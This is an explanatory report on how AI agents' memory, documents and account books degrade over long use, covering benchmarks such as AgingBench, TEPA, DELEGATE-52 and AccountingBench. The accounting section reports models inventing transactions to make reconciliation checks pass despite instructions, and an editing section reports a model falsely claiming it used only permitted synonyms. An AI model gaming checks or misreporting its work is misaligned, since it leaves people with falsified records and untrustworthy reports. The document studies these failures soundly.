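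The researchers also tested one lesson by removing it and rerunning the same tasks. A memory system had written eight lessons from 128 perfect purchases in WebShop, a simulated shop, and one of them advised the agent to keep turning pages until a suitable item appeared, with no rule for when to stop. Without that lesson, GPT-5-mini's successes rose from 18 to 23 out of 50 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 7 to 14, and both models turned fewer than half as many pages. Each condition had only one run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The method also needs tasks that someone can repeat and score. WebShop scores every purchase, but the supplier agent gets no feedback on its payment terms until a supplier complains.

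## Facts that go out of date, and the AgingBench tests

The false entries and bad lessons described so far were wrong when the agent wrote them, but an entry can also start out correct and go out of date. Suppose that in the third week Hartmann really does change its payment term, from 30 days to 14. The agent's note of 30 days came from a genuine contract, but every payment based on it will now be late. The agent has to notice the change, find each copy of the old term and stop using it.

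### Four ways an agent ages

In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin introduce AgingBench, a test that measures how an agent's accuracy changes over its working life while the model's weights stay fixed. A program generates a long series of sessions with a known answer to every question. The agent works through the sessions in order, and the researchers question it along the way. They sort the causes of decline into four mechanisms.

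| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | A summary drops a detail that matters later | The dose of a medicine becomes "a daily medication" |
| Interference | Similar entries pile up and the agent picks the wrong one | Asked for the dining budget ($309), the agent gives the travel budget ($450) |
| Revision | A fact changes, and the agent fails to update it or a figure that depends on it | A running total misses one expense |
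| Maintenance | A clean-up, a new prompt or a new model alters the agent | A regular Tuesday appointment disappears after the harness compacts the memory |

One mistake in a running total affects every later answer. Suppose a budget starts at $500 and the user reports expenses of $40, $25 and $60. If the agent misses the $25, its notes show $400 left instead of $375, and every later balance is $25 too high even if the agent subtracts correctly from then on. AgingBench classes an error in a total as compounding if it does not shrink over three checks in a row. The missed $25 would qualify, so the label includes some errors that stay the same size and cause no new mistakes.

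The May 2026 version of AgingBench covered 14 models and seven scenarios, including a research assistant, a lifestyle assistant and a coding agent, but its main runs lasted only 8 to 12 sessions. A later revision covers six models, ten memory systems and six scenarios, and uses histories of 50 or 200 sessions.

### The shape of the decline

In the May version, the harness compressed the agent's memory after every session. In the research scenario, the share of key terms that survived halved after five to eight sessions for all eight models that used the ordinary compression prompt. The researchers retested four models with a more careful prompt. For two of them, the share never fell to half during the run, but Qwen3-8B did no better than before.

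The revised version shows how much the agent's accuracy depends on the kind of memory it uses. The user states each fact once, in the first eight sessions, and later sessions introduce similar facts about other people. The table gives the share of questions about the original facts that the agent answered correctly at sessions 8 and 50.

| Kind of memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
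|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Search over the raw record | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

Newer models almost eliminated the decline when agents used the whole history or a notebook, but not when they used search or summaries. The raw record still contained every fact at session 50, but search failed because the record also contained a dozen rival facts for each one. Keeping raw records helped a lot with grid puzzles, but it does not help if the agent retrieves the wrong fact. The summary had room for only about 2% of the words it replaced.

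In one case, a user said in session 4 that she was loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence. The memory system rewrote its summary after each session, and the line about the brand moved from 40% of the way through the text at session 8 to 93% at session 30. The rewrites then exceeded the word limit, so the software cut the excess from the end, and the brand was gone by session 35. Until then, the agent's answers showed no sign of a problem.

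Facts that keep changing are harder still. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna on histories of 200 sessions in which some facts, such as which coworking space someone used, took 6 to 30 different values in succession. They asked the model about these facts at the end.

| Number of values | Current value, by search | Current value, whole history | Previous value, whole history | How many values, whole history |
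|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 83% | 64% | 6% |

The model answered at least 96% of questions about facts that never changed, so the length of the history was not the problem. Search fails once there are more old values than one search returns. The count fails even when the model can see every value, because it must go through the whole history to work it out. The whole-history figures come from only about 36 questions each, but a fall from 92% to 6% is too large to be chance. Larger models also did not track running totals any better in the May version, where the budget error was 64 for Qwen3-14B and 227 for GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such figures in structured form and updating them as changes arrive.

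### Good behaviour with wrong facts

The lifestyle assistant in the May version had to respect limits the user had set, such as a budget. Zhu and colleagues tracked whether its answers openly broke a limit and, separately, whether they contained the right values. Violations stayed near zero throughout, but by the last session the answers contained the right value in only 37% to 67% of the checks, depending on the model. The agent still discussed budgets and preferences fluently after its memory no longer contained the figures.

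An operator who monitored the agent for rule-breaking would have seen nothing wrong. This may be partly because an answer too vague to include a figure can't exceed a limit. The scoring also looked for the exact value in the text, so it may have marked down some sensible answers that did not repeat the figure. Even so, an answer without the figure does not help a user who asks what the limit is.

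### Finding the faulty step

A wrong answer does not reveal whether the agent failed to write the fact down, failed to find it or failed to use it. To separate these, the researchers put the same questions to the agent under three conditions. In the normal condition, the agent uses its own memory and its own search. With perfect search, the harness hands the model every relevant entry from the agent's own store. With perfect memory, it hands over the relevant passages of the original conversation instead. The differences give the share of errors that arises at each step:

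retrieval error = accuracy with perfect search − normal accuracy

writing error = accuracy with perfect memory − accuracy with perfect search

use error = 100% − accuracy with perfect memory

If an agent scored 50%, 70% and 95% (invented figures), 20 points of its errors would come from retrieval, 25 from writing and 5 from use.

The revised version applies this to a case in which the user's budgeting app, PennyTrack, worked with a service called ZephyrBank. Much later, the user mentioned that Alex used an app called CoinWatch, and that "it" worked with StarlingBank. When asked which service the user's own budgeting app worked with, six of seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank.

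Three of the six systems answered correctly when given perfect search, so they needed better retrieval rather than a larger memory. The raw-record system, for example, had found the sentences about both banks but not the ones that linked CoinWatch to Alex. The other three answered correctly only when given the original conversation. Mem0 had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was, and two summaries had left out ZephyrBank.

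Zhu and colleagues present the method as a guide to where repairs should start, not as proof of a cause. It also understates errors of use, because the passages it supplies contain only relevant evidence. Given only that evidence, GPT-6 Luna failed on about 2% of questions at session 50, but it failed on 20% when the researchers mixed the same evidence into what Mem0's search had returned.

### Clean-ups and new models

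The researchers tested the effect of maintenance by running the same sessions with and without an event such as deleting the history. In the May version, the results were erratic. After a deletion, the final score under the ordinary compression prompt ranged from 21 points lower to 4 points higher than in the undisturbed run. With the careful prompt, Gemma 4 31B lost 50 points and Qwen3-8B gained 21. Some models already scored close to zero, so their scores could not fall much further. Among agents that kept their own files, moving those files lowered the scores of all four Claude models by 10 to 21 points but raised GPT-4o's by 18. The mix of gains and losses suggests a lot of noise, although the consistent drop among the Claude models is harder to attribute to noise.

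In one test in the revised version, the researchers switched the model that wrote the memory from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-6 Luna, or the reverse, at session 30. For seven of the ten systems, this changed the loss of stored facts by a point or less. These systems keep facts mostly as separate entries, so the new model rarely needed to change the old ones.

The other three rewrite what they store, and the new model mattered more for them. When GPT-4o-mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost 18 points more of its stored facts than it would have otherwise. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o-mini, the loss was 21 points smaller. Results varied so much between histories that neither average is precise. The test also kept the same model for answering questions, whereas a real upgrade would usually replace that model too.

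An agent can suddenly lose stored information without any outside event. In one history, GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes from its notebook in a single routine update and left five. In its next answers, the agent admitted that the information was missing. Then the notebook filled up again with facts about other people, and the agent named a roommate's favourite cosmetics brand as the user's own.

### When an old fact is worse than none

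An agent with no note of Hartmann's term would have to look it up, but the old note would lead it to pay late. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of harm with a simulated agent that did 160 tasks in four phases of 40. The agent chose a tool for each task, and its memory recorded which tool had worked for which kind of task. In the third phase, called the reversal, the environment began to reject the tool that had worked before and accept another, without announcing the change. The table shows the agent's success during that phase.

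| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps every entry in use | 21% |
| Overwrites an entry when another tool succeeds | 21% |
| None | 31% |
| Clears itself after a failure | 80% |
| Retires contradicted entries (TEPA) | 95% |

The agent without memory chose the right tool about three times in ten, while the agent with the full memory kept returning to the old tool. Overwriting did not help, because the system overwrote an entry only after the agent succeeded with another tool, and the old entry made the agent less likely to try one.

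Zhou and colleagues state the condition for this in terms of three quantities. Let ξ be the chance that the agent's search brings up an outdated entry, η the chance that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still valid. Memory does worse than no memory when

ξ × η > b

If outdated entries came up in 80% of tasks and the agent followed them half the time, memory would cause errors in 40% of tasks. Memory would then be worth having only if its valid entries prevented at least that many errors.

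TEPA files each entry under a key, such as "Hartmann, payment term", and counts how often later evidence has supported it (s) and contradicted it (f). It then estimates the chance that the entry is still valid:

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if its estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be far too slow, since an entry with 40 successes would need 95 failures to fall that low. A second rule uses only recent results and retires the entry if fewer than about a third of them were successes. With this rule, the agent failed only about two of the 40 tasks after the reversal, mostly at the start. Retired entries go to an archive for people to inspect and can be restored if the facts change back. In the other three phases, TEPA was only about two points behind the memory that kept everything in use, on average, going by the reported totals.

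A program chose the tools in these 160 tasks, without a language model, and it followed its memory mechanically. The 21% is therefore the result for an agent that trusts its notes completely, and it doesn't show how much a real model would trust them. The same pattern appeared on real data files, but that test also used the program.

*When Memory Lies* (2026) tested agents that moved through an environment with deadly spots, using an outdated stored map. When GPT-4o trusted the map, it succeeded in 14.4% of runs and died in 74.4%, compared with 28.8% success and 28.0% deaths when it had no map. Checking each entry before use removed most of the harm. Even with these checks, having no memory remained competitive or safer for Claude and Qwen models.

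### The difficulty of retiring a fact

When a new fact is stated plainly, replacing the old one seems to work well. Zhou and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash answer 300 questions about facts that changed over the course of a text. TEPA and a memory that kept only the newest value both reached 89%, while a memory that kept everything in use reached 58%. TEPA did worse than the memory that kept everything on harder material, scoring 4% against 8% on questions that required linking several facts, and 0% against 35% on the longest inputs. On a stream of changing user preferences, it did no better overall than having no memory.

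TEPA's tests also supplied the keys by fixed rules, so the software could always match entries about the same thing. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the keys, success after the reversal fell from 95% to 78%. *MoM* (2026) explains why an agent cannot use the standard database solution of keeping the old value and marking it as replaced. An agent has to infer from ordinary language which entries concern the same fact, a fallible model decides which one takes precedence, and the model that reads the store receives only part of it.

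The original Hartmann mistake shows the danger of always replacing an old value with the newest one. Even when working as designed, a system that did this would have replaced the correct 30-day term with the one-time 60-day term.

A model that edits the store can also delete facts that nobody has contradicted. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model looks at the five stored facts most similar to each new statement and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete each one. Only 1.3% of answers were outdated, but for 13.3% of the facts no version remained in the search results, because the model had deleted similar facts that the new statement did not affect. Counting only outdated answers would miss these deletions.

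AgingBench shows the same trade-off across whole systems. It gives each system a loss score for each mechanism, where 0 is best. With GPT-6 Luna, MemoryOS scored 0.00 for compression and 0.85 for revision, so it kept everything, including outdated facts. The memory made of the latest session and a summary scored 0.97 for compression and 0.04 for revision, so it kept up with changes but lost almost everything else. Each changing fact in the test took a new value about every two sessions, so the current value was always recent, which probably helped this memory. The notebook scored well on both with GPT-6 Luna (0.09 and 0.06) but poorly with GPT-4o-mini (0.76 and 0.50).

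An entry can link to its source and still be out of date. In the experiment in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent inherited one-line notes with correct links to the records behind them, but a newer record had since replaced one of those records. Nothing in the note or its link indicated the change, so the agent saw the correction only if it used one of its limited number of checks on that note.

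### How far simulated sessions resemble months of use

AgingBench can measure decline because everything in it is artificial. Its generator plants the facts, so the right answer is known at every point. The questions are mostly fair, since a strong model that could see the entire history answered 99% of them correctly, and an audit flagged only 3.7% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

The same control probably makes the decline faster than it would be in an office. The researchers packed the competing material of 200 sessions into 50, which gave each changing fact 24 values, and few suppliers change their terms that often in 50 working days. A real user would also repeat an important fact or object when the agent got it wrong, while the simulated user states it once and never reacts.

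Other features probably make the test too easy. The generator writes the whole history in advance, and the researchers question the agent on a frozen copy of its memory, so a wrong answer never enters the agent's memory or affects later events. AgingBench therefore cannot show errors compounding the way they could through the supplier agent's payment log. Most of its questions also have a single name or number as the answer, whereas a month of office work depends on many facts at once.

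Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked their results against deployed agents. Their curves are better evidence of which memory designs fail, and how, than of how many weeks an agent will stay reliable. The curves also go out of date as newer models are released. With 50 sessions in context, GPT-4o-mini answered 8% of questions correctly, while Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 97%.

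## Documents edited twenty times over

An agent's mistakes also build up in the documents it maintains. Suppose the clerk asks the supplier agent to sort the register by country, and the agent accidentally changes a payment term while rewriting the file. The next day's edit and every later one start from the damaged copy. This can happen even if the agent's notes are accurate and it hasn't lost any instructions.

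In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how much of a document survives a long series of edits. They had 19 models edit real documents from 52 professional domains, in a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. Each edit took place in a new session, so errors could pass from one edit to the next only through the document.

### An edit and its inverse

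To score an edit, a tester normally needs a correct version to compare it with, and writing thousands of these by hand would take too long. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with an instruction that reverses it.

One document in the study is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model splits the ledger into separate files by expense category, then merges them back into one ledger in date order in a new session. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in content is an error. The researchers call this pair of edits a round trip. Other round trips convert the ledger's amounts to euros and back, or rewrite the ledger in Beancount, a bookkeeping format, and back. If an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the sections, the researchers instruct the model to save that information in a separate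 file.

The result of each round trip was the starting point for the next, and ten round trips made 20 interactions. Most documents came with fewer than ten kinds of edit, so the model repeated some of them. The documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and each prompt also contained 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the edit did not need, such as Hack Club's reimbursement policy. In the main experiment the model had no tools, so it read everything and wrote out the edited files in full.

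Ordinary text comparison would give misleading scores. Reordering a recipe's ingredients changes many characters but does no harm, while changing 200 g of butter to 800 g changes one character and ruins the dish. The researchers therefore wrote a program for each domain that extracts a document's content and compares it with the original. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%, and 0.2 kg of butter counts as the same as 200 g. They also tested each program by deleting parts of a document. If a quarter of the parts were missing, the score could be no higher than 75%.

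### Average losses

After 20 interactions, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost or altered an average of 25% of the documents' content. The average across all 19 models was 50%.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally preserved files with a repetitive structure better than prose, although this explained only a small part of the differences.

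The researchers also ran four OpenAI models for 100 interactions. In this run, GPT-5.4's score fell 27 points to 72.9% over the first 20 interactions, then another 14 points to 58.7% over the next 80. GPT-4.1 ended at 33.3%.

The decline probably slowed partly because the longer run added no new kinds of edit. In a separate test on one document per domain, GPT-5.4 scored 87% after making the same edit and its inverse ten times, but 67% when it alternated between different edits. Real work that keeps requiring new kinds of edit might therefore damage documents more over 100 interactions than this run did.

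### Sudden drops in single documents

Most of the damage to individual documents comes in large drops, although the averages make the decline look gradual. Laban and colleagues counted every round trip that lowered a document's score by at least ten points. They write that these drops explain about 80% of the total damage, and in their detailed results the share ranges from 81% to 97%, depending on the model.

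| Model | Average score after 20 interactions | Documents with at least one large drop | Share of damage from large drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9% | 38.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1% | 49.7% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 55.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4 | 59.3% | 61.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 71.5% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 38.1% of the documents ever had a large drop. Large drops lowered the average across all documents by 19.2 points, so the documents that had them lost about 50 points each on average (19.2 / 0.381). Smaller losses lowered the average by only 3 points over all ten round trips. A ledger that Gemini has edited 20 times is therefore likely to be either close to intact or badly damaged, and probably few ledgers are near the 81% average.

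Most of the figures from Laban and colleagues seem to fit rare large errors that stay in the file better than the compounding errors they describe. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of documents had a large drop in the first round trip. At a constant risk, 78% would have had one after ten round trips (1 − 0.861¹⁰), and the share could have been higher if damage made further damage more likely. The actual share was 55%. The documents that had no large drop in the early edits were probably the easier ones, so this does not rule out compounding in documents that were already damaged. As some direct evidence of such compounding, a model that judged a sample of the steps rated 8% of the instructions in the worst-scoring round trips as impossible to carry out, which can happen when an earlier error has removed the material they refer to.

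A good start is less reassuring when a document's quality can drop suddenly. Even if the clerk finds nothing wrong with the register after three edits, the fourth can still ruin it. But checking after every edit has a good chance of catching most of the damage, because a few edits cause nearly all of it.

Some kinds of damage are easier to see than others. To separate deletion from corruption, the researchers counted the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after a round trip. If a ledger of 100 entries came back with 90 and scored 70%, they would attribute 10 points of the loss to deletion and 20 to corruption. Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for the weak models GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second analysis, which labelled each failure by type, the gap between models was smaller, and deletion made up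 28% to 43% of failures for every model.

The errors that remain in stronger models are harder to spot. A person may notice that a ledger has become shorter, but a ledger with the right number of entries and several wrong amounts looks normal.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document length on GPT-5.4 in five domains. They shortened 10,000-token documents by removing entries, so that the same six edits applied to every version. After 20 interactions, the score was 91% for documents of 1,000 tokens, 79% for 4,000 and 60% for 10,000. An organisation's ledger for a whole year may be much longer than 10,000 tokens.

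Files that the edits did not need also lowered scores. When the researchers removed them, the final scores of four OpenAI models rose by 3 to 8 points. Hack Club's other accounts resemble its ledger, so this result fits the finding that similar but irrelevant text weakens recall.

The same four models all did worse when the researchers gave them a simple harness with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python programs, even though such tools let an agent change one line without retyping the rest. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3% and GPT-4.1 from 49.5% to 40.4%, and the average loss was 6 points. The agents needed around 8 to 12 tool calls per edit and read two to five times as much text. They opened only about a fifth of the irrelevant files, so those files don't explain the result.

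The harness had no tool for replacing a single passage, so to change one line an agent had to write a Python program or overwrite the whole file. Overwriting was more common. GPT-4.1 made 10% of its edits using only code, and GPT-5.4 made 45% that way. Commercial coding agents usually have a tool for small replacements, but even with one, many of the edits in DELEGATE-52 would have required changes throughout the file.

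### Is the test too harsh?

A 25% loss does not predict what 20 ordinary requests would do to a document, because the test differs from normal use. Users don't split a ledger and merge it again ten times in a row. Each score covers two edits, so a user who only needed the split would meet only some of the errors. The edits also reorganise or convert the whole document, while a clerk often wants to change one cell. No one checked the results between steps, whereas a user who saw that half the ledger was missing would restore the old version.

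Other features of the test make it too easy. A model that returned the document unchanged would score 100%, and one that made only part of the change would have less to reverse. The researchers had GPT-5.4 judge whether the models had attempted the edits in 12,409 steps. The models had attempted at least part of the task in 94% of the steps, but only part of it in 17%, which probably raised the scores somewhat. Real requests are also vaguer than these instructions, and real documents are often longer.

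After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* addressed some of these points. The post repeats the main result, with losses of 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. It describes the benchmark as a stress test that does not measure task success or user satisfaction, and says the simple harness does not represent production systems. Microsoft also argues that production systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements to support it, and Microsoft sells products of this kind.

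Only a rerun with such a system could settle this. Laban and colleagues released the benchmark, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published results for newer models or a stronger harness. Newer models would probably score higher, since the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later.

### Changing one thing and leaving the rest alone

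Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested commercial products on edits that don't have to be reversed. Their benchmark, OfficeEditBench, has 170 requests to change existing Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For each one, they specified what had to change and what had to stay the same. In one task, California's electricity total is given as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours instead of 20,075,477. The agent must correct the workbook, the chart in the slides and the conclusions drawn from the figure, without altering the raw records or the figures for other states.

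The table shows the share of tasks in which the files passed every check.

| Tasks | Codex | Doubao | WorkBuddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (50): a small change in one file | 84% | 58% | 86% |
| Medium (70): business edits, some across linked files | 63% | 50% | 53% |
| Hard (50): linked changes in three files | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the hard tasks, the products returned valid files in 92% to 100% of cases, so a user who only opened them would have seen nothing wrong. The zeros reflect incomplete edits as well as damage to protected content, because no product made all the required changes in any hard task.

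The easy tasks show the difference between the two kinds of failure more clearly. Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50, but in eight of the 20 Excel tasks it also unhid a worksheet, which nobody had asked for. Wu and Wu do not claim that this made the workbooks unusable.

Some of WorkBuddy's failures on the medium tasks would cause trouble only later. In one workbook, a cell showed the correct average but no longer updated when the data changed. According to the person who ran the tests, the agent had replaced the formula with a fixed number. In another task, the agent changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice, an omission that a clerk checking only the new deadline would have missed.

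Some of the failures were false alarms. One check rejected a chart that used the exact approved figure because the reference answer had rounded it, a difference of 23 megawatt-hours in 20 million. Wu and Wu also tested the products under different conditions and with different numbers of attempts, so the table is not a fair ranking. Each task was a single request, so the benchmark shows how an edit can damage other content but not how such damage accumulates.

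### Checks that pass over damaged text

Some damage is obvious when someone opens the file. In *WordEval* (2026), 41 of 303 Word documents that agents had edited either would not open in Word or failed checks of the file's structure. Damage inside a file that opens normally takes a better check to find, and agents seldom run one. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that seven coding models followed only 6% to 14% of their editing turns with a recognisable check.

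A check can also test the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to stop lines from running into the margin of a typeset document, and it could only replace words with synonyms from an approved list. Kimi-K2.7-Code swapped words and compiled the document without warnings, which showed only that the lines now fitted. It then displayed the differences from the original, including a change from "vulnerable" to "weak" in the opening sentence, and reported that it had used only allowed synonyms. The grader found changes that the list did not permit.

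This happened in a run where the harness reminded the agent to fix whatever its edits had broken. In another run without the reminder, the same model wrote a short program that compared every replacement with the list, and the model passed. Reminders raised average accuracy slightly in most of the tests, so these two runs are not evidence that reminders do harm. They show how much the outcome depends on whether the check covers the actual requirement.

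Zhang and colleagues compared 17 ways of organising such checks on two sets of coding tasks. Making the agent recheck its own work before finishing changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +6.2 percentage points and sometimes raised the cost by more than half. It worked better to have a separate, cheaper model examine the result in a fresh context, run its own tests and report problems to the agent. This raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points on the first set and 3.9 to 6.6 on the second, and cost at most 25% more. Even with the best version of this review, the agents failed about 35% of the tasks in the first set.

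A reviewing model would probably help less with documents than with code, because it can run code but can only check a recipe or a contract by reading it. Laban and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how closely edited documents matched their originals. When the edited document and the original were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from domain-specific programs. Model judges tended to give high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors, and the strongest models mostly cause this kind of damage.

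A program can do better if the request makes clear what may change. If the clerk asks the agent to sort the supplier register, no values should change, and a short script can compare each supplier's old and new rows and list any that do. Comparing formulas as well as values would have caught the fixed number in WorkBuddy's spreadsheet. But if the clerk asks for a full rewrite of a report, almost every line may change, so somebody has to read the new version against the old one.

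## Account books and gene lists altered by automated tools

Account books are easier to check than most documents because they can be compared with an outside record. Each month, a bookkeeper reconciles the ledger, the company's own list of transactions, with the bank statement by comparing their closing balances. If payments still in transit do not explain a difference, one of the records is wrong, usually the ledger. Reconciliation should stop errors from building up from month to month, but an agent that writes the ledger can also make the check pass.

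### A year of one company's books

In July 2025, Penrose, a New York company that sells accounting software, published AccountingBench, a benchmark in which language models closed a real software company's books month by month. Penrose compared the models' balances with those of a certified public accountant. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the data covered one year at a company with millions of dollars in revenue.

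Members of the Penrose team explained the design in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage. The ledger already held eight months of transactions, so a model could look up how the company had treated similar payments. The model could query the records, run Python code and build its own tools. Its context started empty each month, but it could look up its earlier decisions and comments. To pass the reconciliation check, it had to identify the transactions that made up the difference between the ledger and the bank statement.

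After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. Later in the year they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Penrose ran each experiment three times and charted the run with the highest final accuracy, so a typical run probably did worse.

Some of this decline would have happened even if the models made no more mistakes in December than in January, because balances carry over from month to month. A model that added a 1% error to the balances each month, always in the same direction, would be about 12% off after a year. The final figure alone is therefore weak evidence that errors were causing further errors.

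The team's description of the later months is better evidence. They wrote that the first month went well because the opening balances were correct and the past transactions gave the models patterns to follow. In later months, a model might find that a bank account's opening balance in the ledger differed from the bank's by more than $100,000. It tended to do nothing or to make one pass through the new transactions without removing duplicates, so the next month started from books that were harder to untangle. Restarting a model from the accountant's books halfway through the year would show how much of the later error came from the damaged ledger. A crowded context window is unlikely to be the main cause, since the harness emptied it every month.

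### Passing the check with a false entry

The models still passed many of the checks while their books were going wrong. They did so by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up, according to a passage of Penrose's report that a reader quoted in the discussion. In one log, an agent struggling with plus and minus signs wrote, "Let me just find a historical transaction that would make up the difference".

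Penrose had explicitly told the models not to game the check. A team member wrote that these instructions reduced the behaviour at first, but that the models eventually ignored them. The team thought the errors looked more like attempts to satisfy the check than simple invention.

An invented example shows why the check cannot tell the difference. Suppose the supplier agent also keeps the company's cash account. Its ledger shows $48,200 and the bank statement $50,000. The agent has missed a refund of $2,400 from Hartmann and a bank fee of $600, so the correct repair is

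48,200 + 2,400 − 600 = 50,000

The agent finds neither and enters a refund of $1,800 from another supplier:

48,200 + 1,800 = 50,000

Both ledgers pass, but the second still shows Hartmann owing the company $2,400, omits the fee and includes a supplier refund that never happened. If the agent finds the real refund and the real fee the following month and records them, the ledger will be $1,800 too high. The agent must then find its own false entry or invent another.

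Several people in the discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers do something similar. Bookkeepers call a figure that forces two totals to agree a "plug". If the bookkeeper labels the plug, an auditor at least knows where to look, whereas the agent's $1,800 looks like any other refund.

Reconciliation also misses errors that leave the total unchanged. Claude recorded a hosting cost as a software subscription, although hosting is part of this company's cost of providing its service. The bank balance was the same either way, but the mistake made the service look more profitable than it was. One commenter objected that an accountant can't be expected to know what every vendor does. The team answered that the past transactions included hosting costs, and that the models often, but not always, followed them.

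Penrose has a commercial interest in the finding that general-purpose models cannot keep books on their own, and its results come from one company. The team deliberately gave the models little structure and expected a more rigid harness to do better. The models also date from mid-2025.

### Accounting tests with newer models

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested nine newer models on 160 tasks at ten fictional companies. Mercor, which recruits experts to help train and test AI models, built the benchmark with Ramp, which sells finance software. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right on all eight attempts. The scores would probably be higher on a random sample of accounting work, because the researchers chose companies whose tasks earlier frontier models had handled badly. Each task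 also covered a single month-end, so the benchmark cannot measure how errors build up from month to month.

It does show how an agent can read too much into two totals that agree. In one task, the agent had to review costs that a law firm had paid on behalf of its clients, which count as an asset because the firm expects to recover them. The firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, found a balance of $0.00 in both the separate list of client costs and the main ledger, and reported that they reconciled and that the ledger needed no dollar adjustment. It had not opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees.

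This agent stopped looking because it took agreement between two records as proof that both were complete. It did not fake anything. Benchek and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the unopened document and secondarily to this inference. They classified 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models and found that most failed through errors of reasoning and none through a faulty tool call. In one reasoning error, Claude Fable 5 accepted a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

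In *FinBalance*, Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave six models bundles of fictional invoices, bank statements and contracts. Each model had to write the ledger entries and then a balance sheet, the summary of what the company owns and owes. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Several models did much better on the entries than on the balance sheet. DeepSeek Chat's entries added up to the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the one it reported was correct in only 7%. The study also tested what happens when a harness reports such disagreements back to the model.

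The researchers then had the harness add up each model's entries, list any differences from the model's reported balance sheet, and let the model revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models they tested. The harness never revealed the right answer, so most of this gain came from models fixing their own sums.

In other bundles, the documents contradicted each other, for example over an invoice total, and the correct response was to report the contradiction and produce no balance sheet. The same feedback made the models worse at this. The share of contradictions identified fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen 3 235B and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. There were only 23 such bundles, so Gemini's drop amounts to three bundles, which the researchers do not treat as significant. Haiku's drop of 12 bundles is too large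 to attribute to chance. A model that missed the contradiction received a list of differences to remove, so it tried to remove them instead of checking whether the documents could be reconciled.

The model produced both the entries and the balance sheet being compared. Their agreement shows that it added correctly, but if it misread an invoice, the same error could appear in both.

### An accurate check that models seldom ran

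In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) used EnterpriseArena to put models in charge of a simulated lending company for 132 months, or until it ran out of cash. Each month the model could close the books, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Closing the books always produced accurate financial statements that the model could not fake, and it was the only way to get them. But the model could not raise money in the same month.

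Two experienced finance professionals also played the simulation, and they spent 94.3% of their monthly actions closing the books. The paper's table gives an average of 19.3%, which includes the humans. The eleven models alone average about 12.5%, ranging from 0% to 28.1%. These figures measure how often the players closed the books, not how accurately they kept them.

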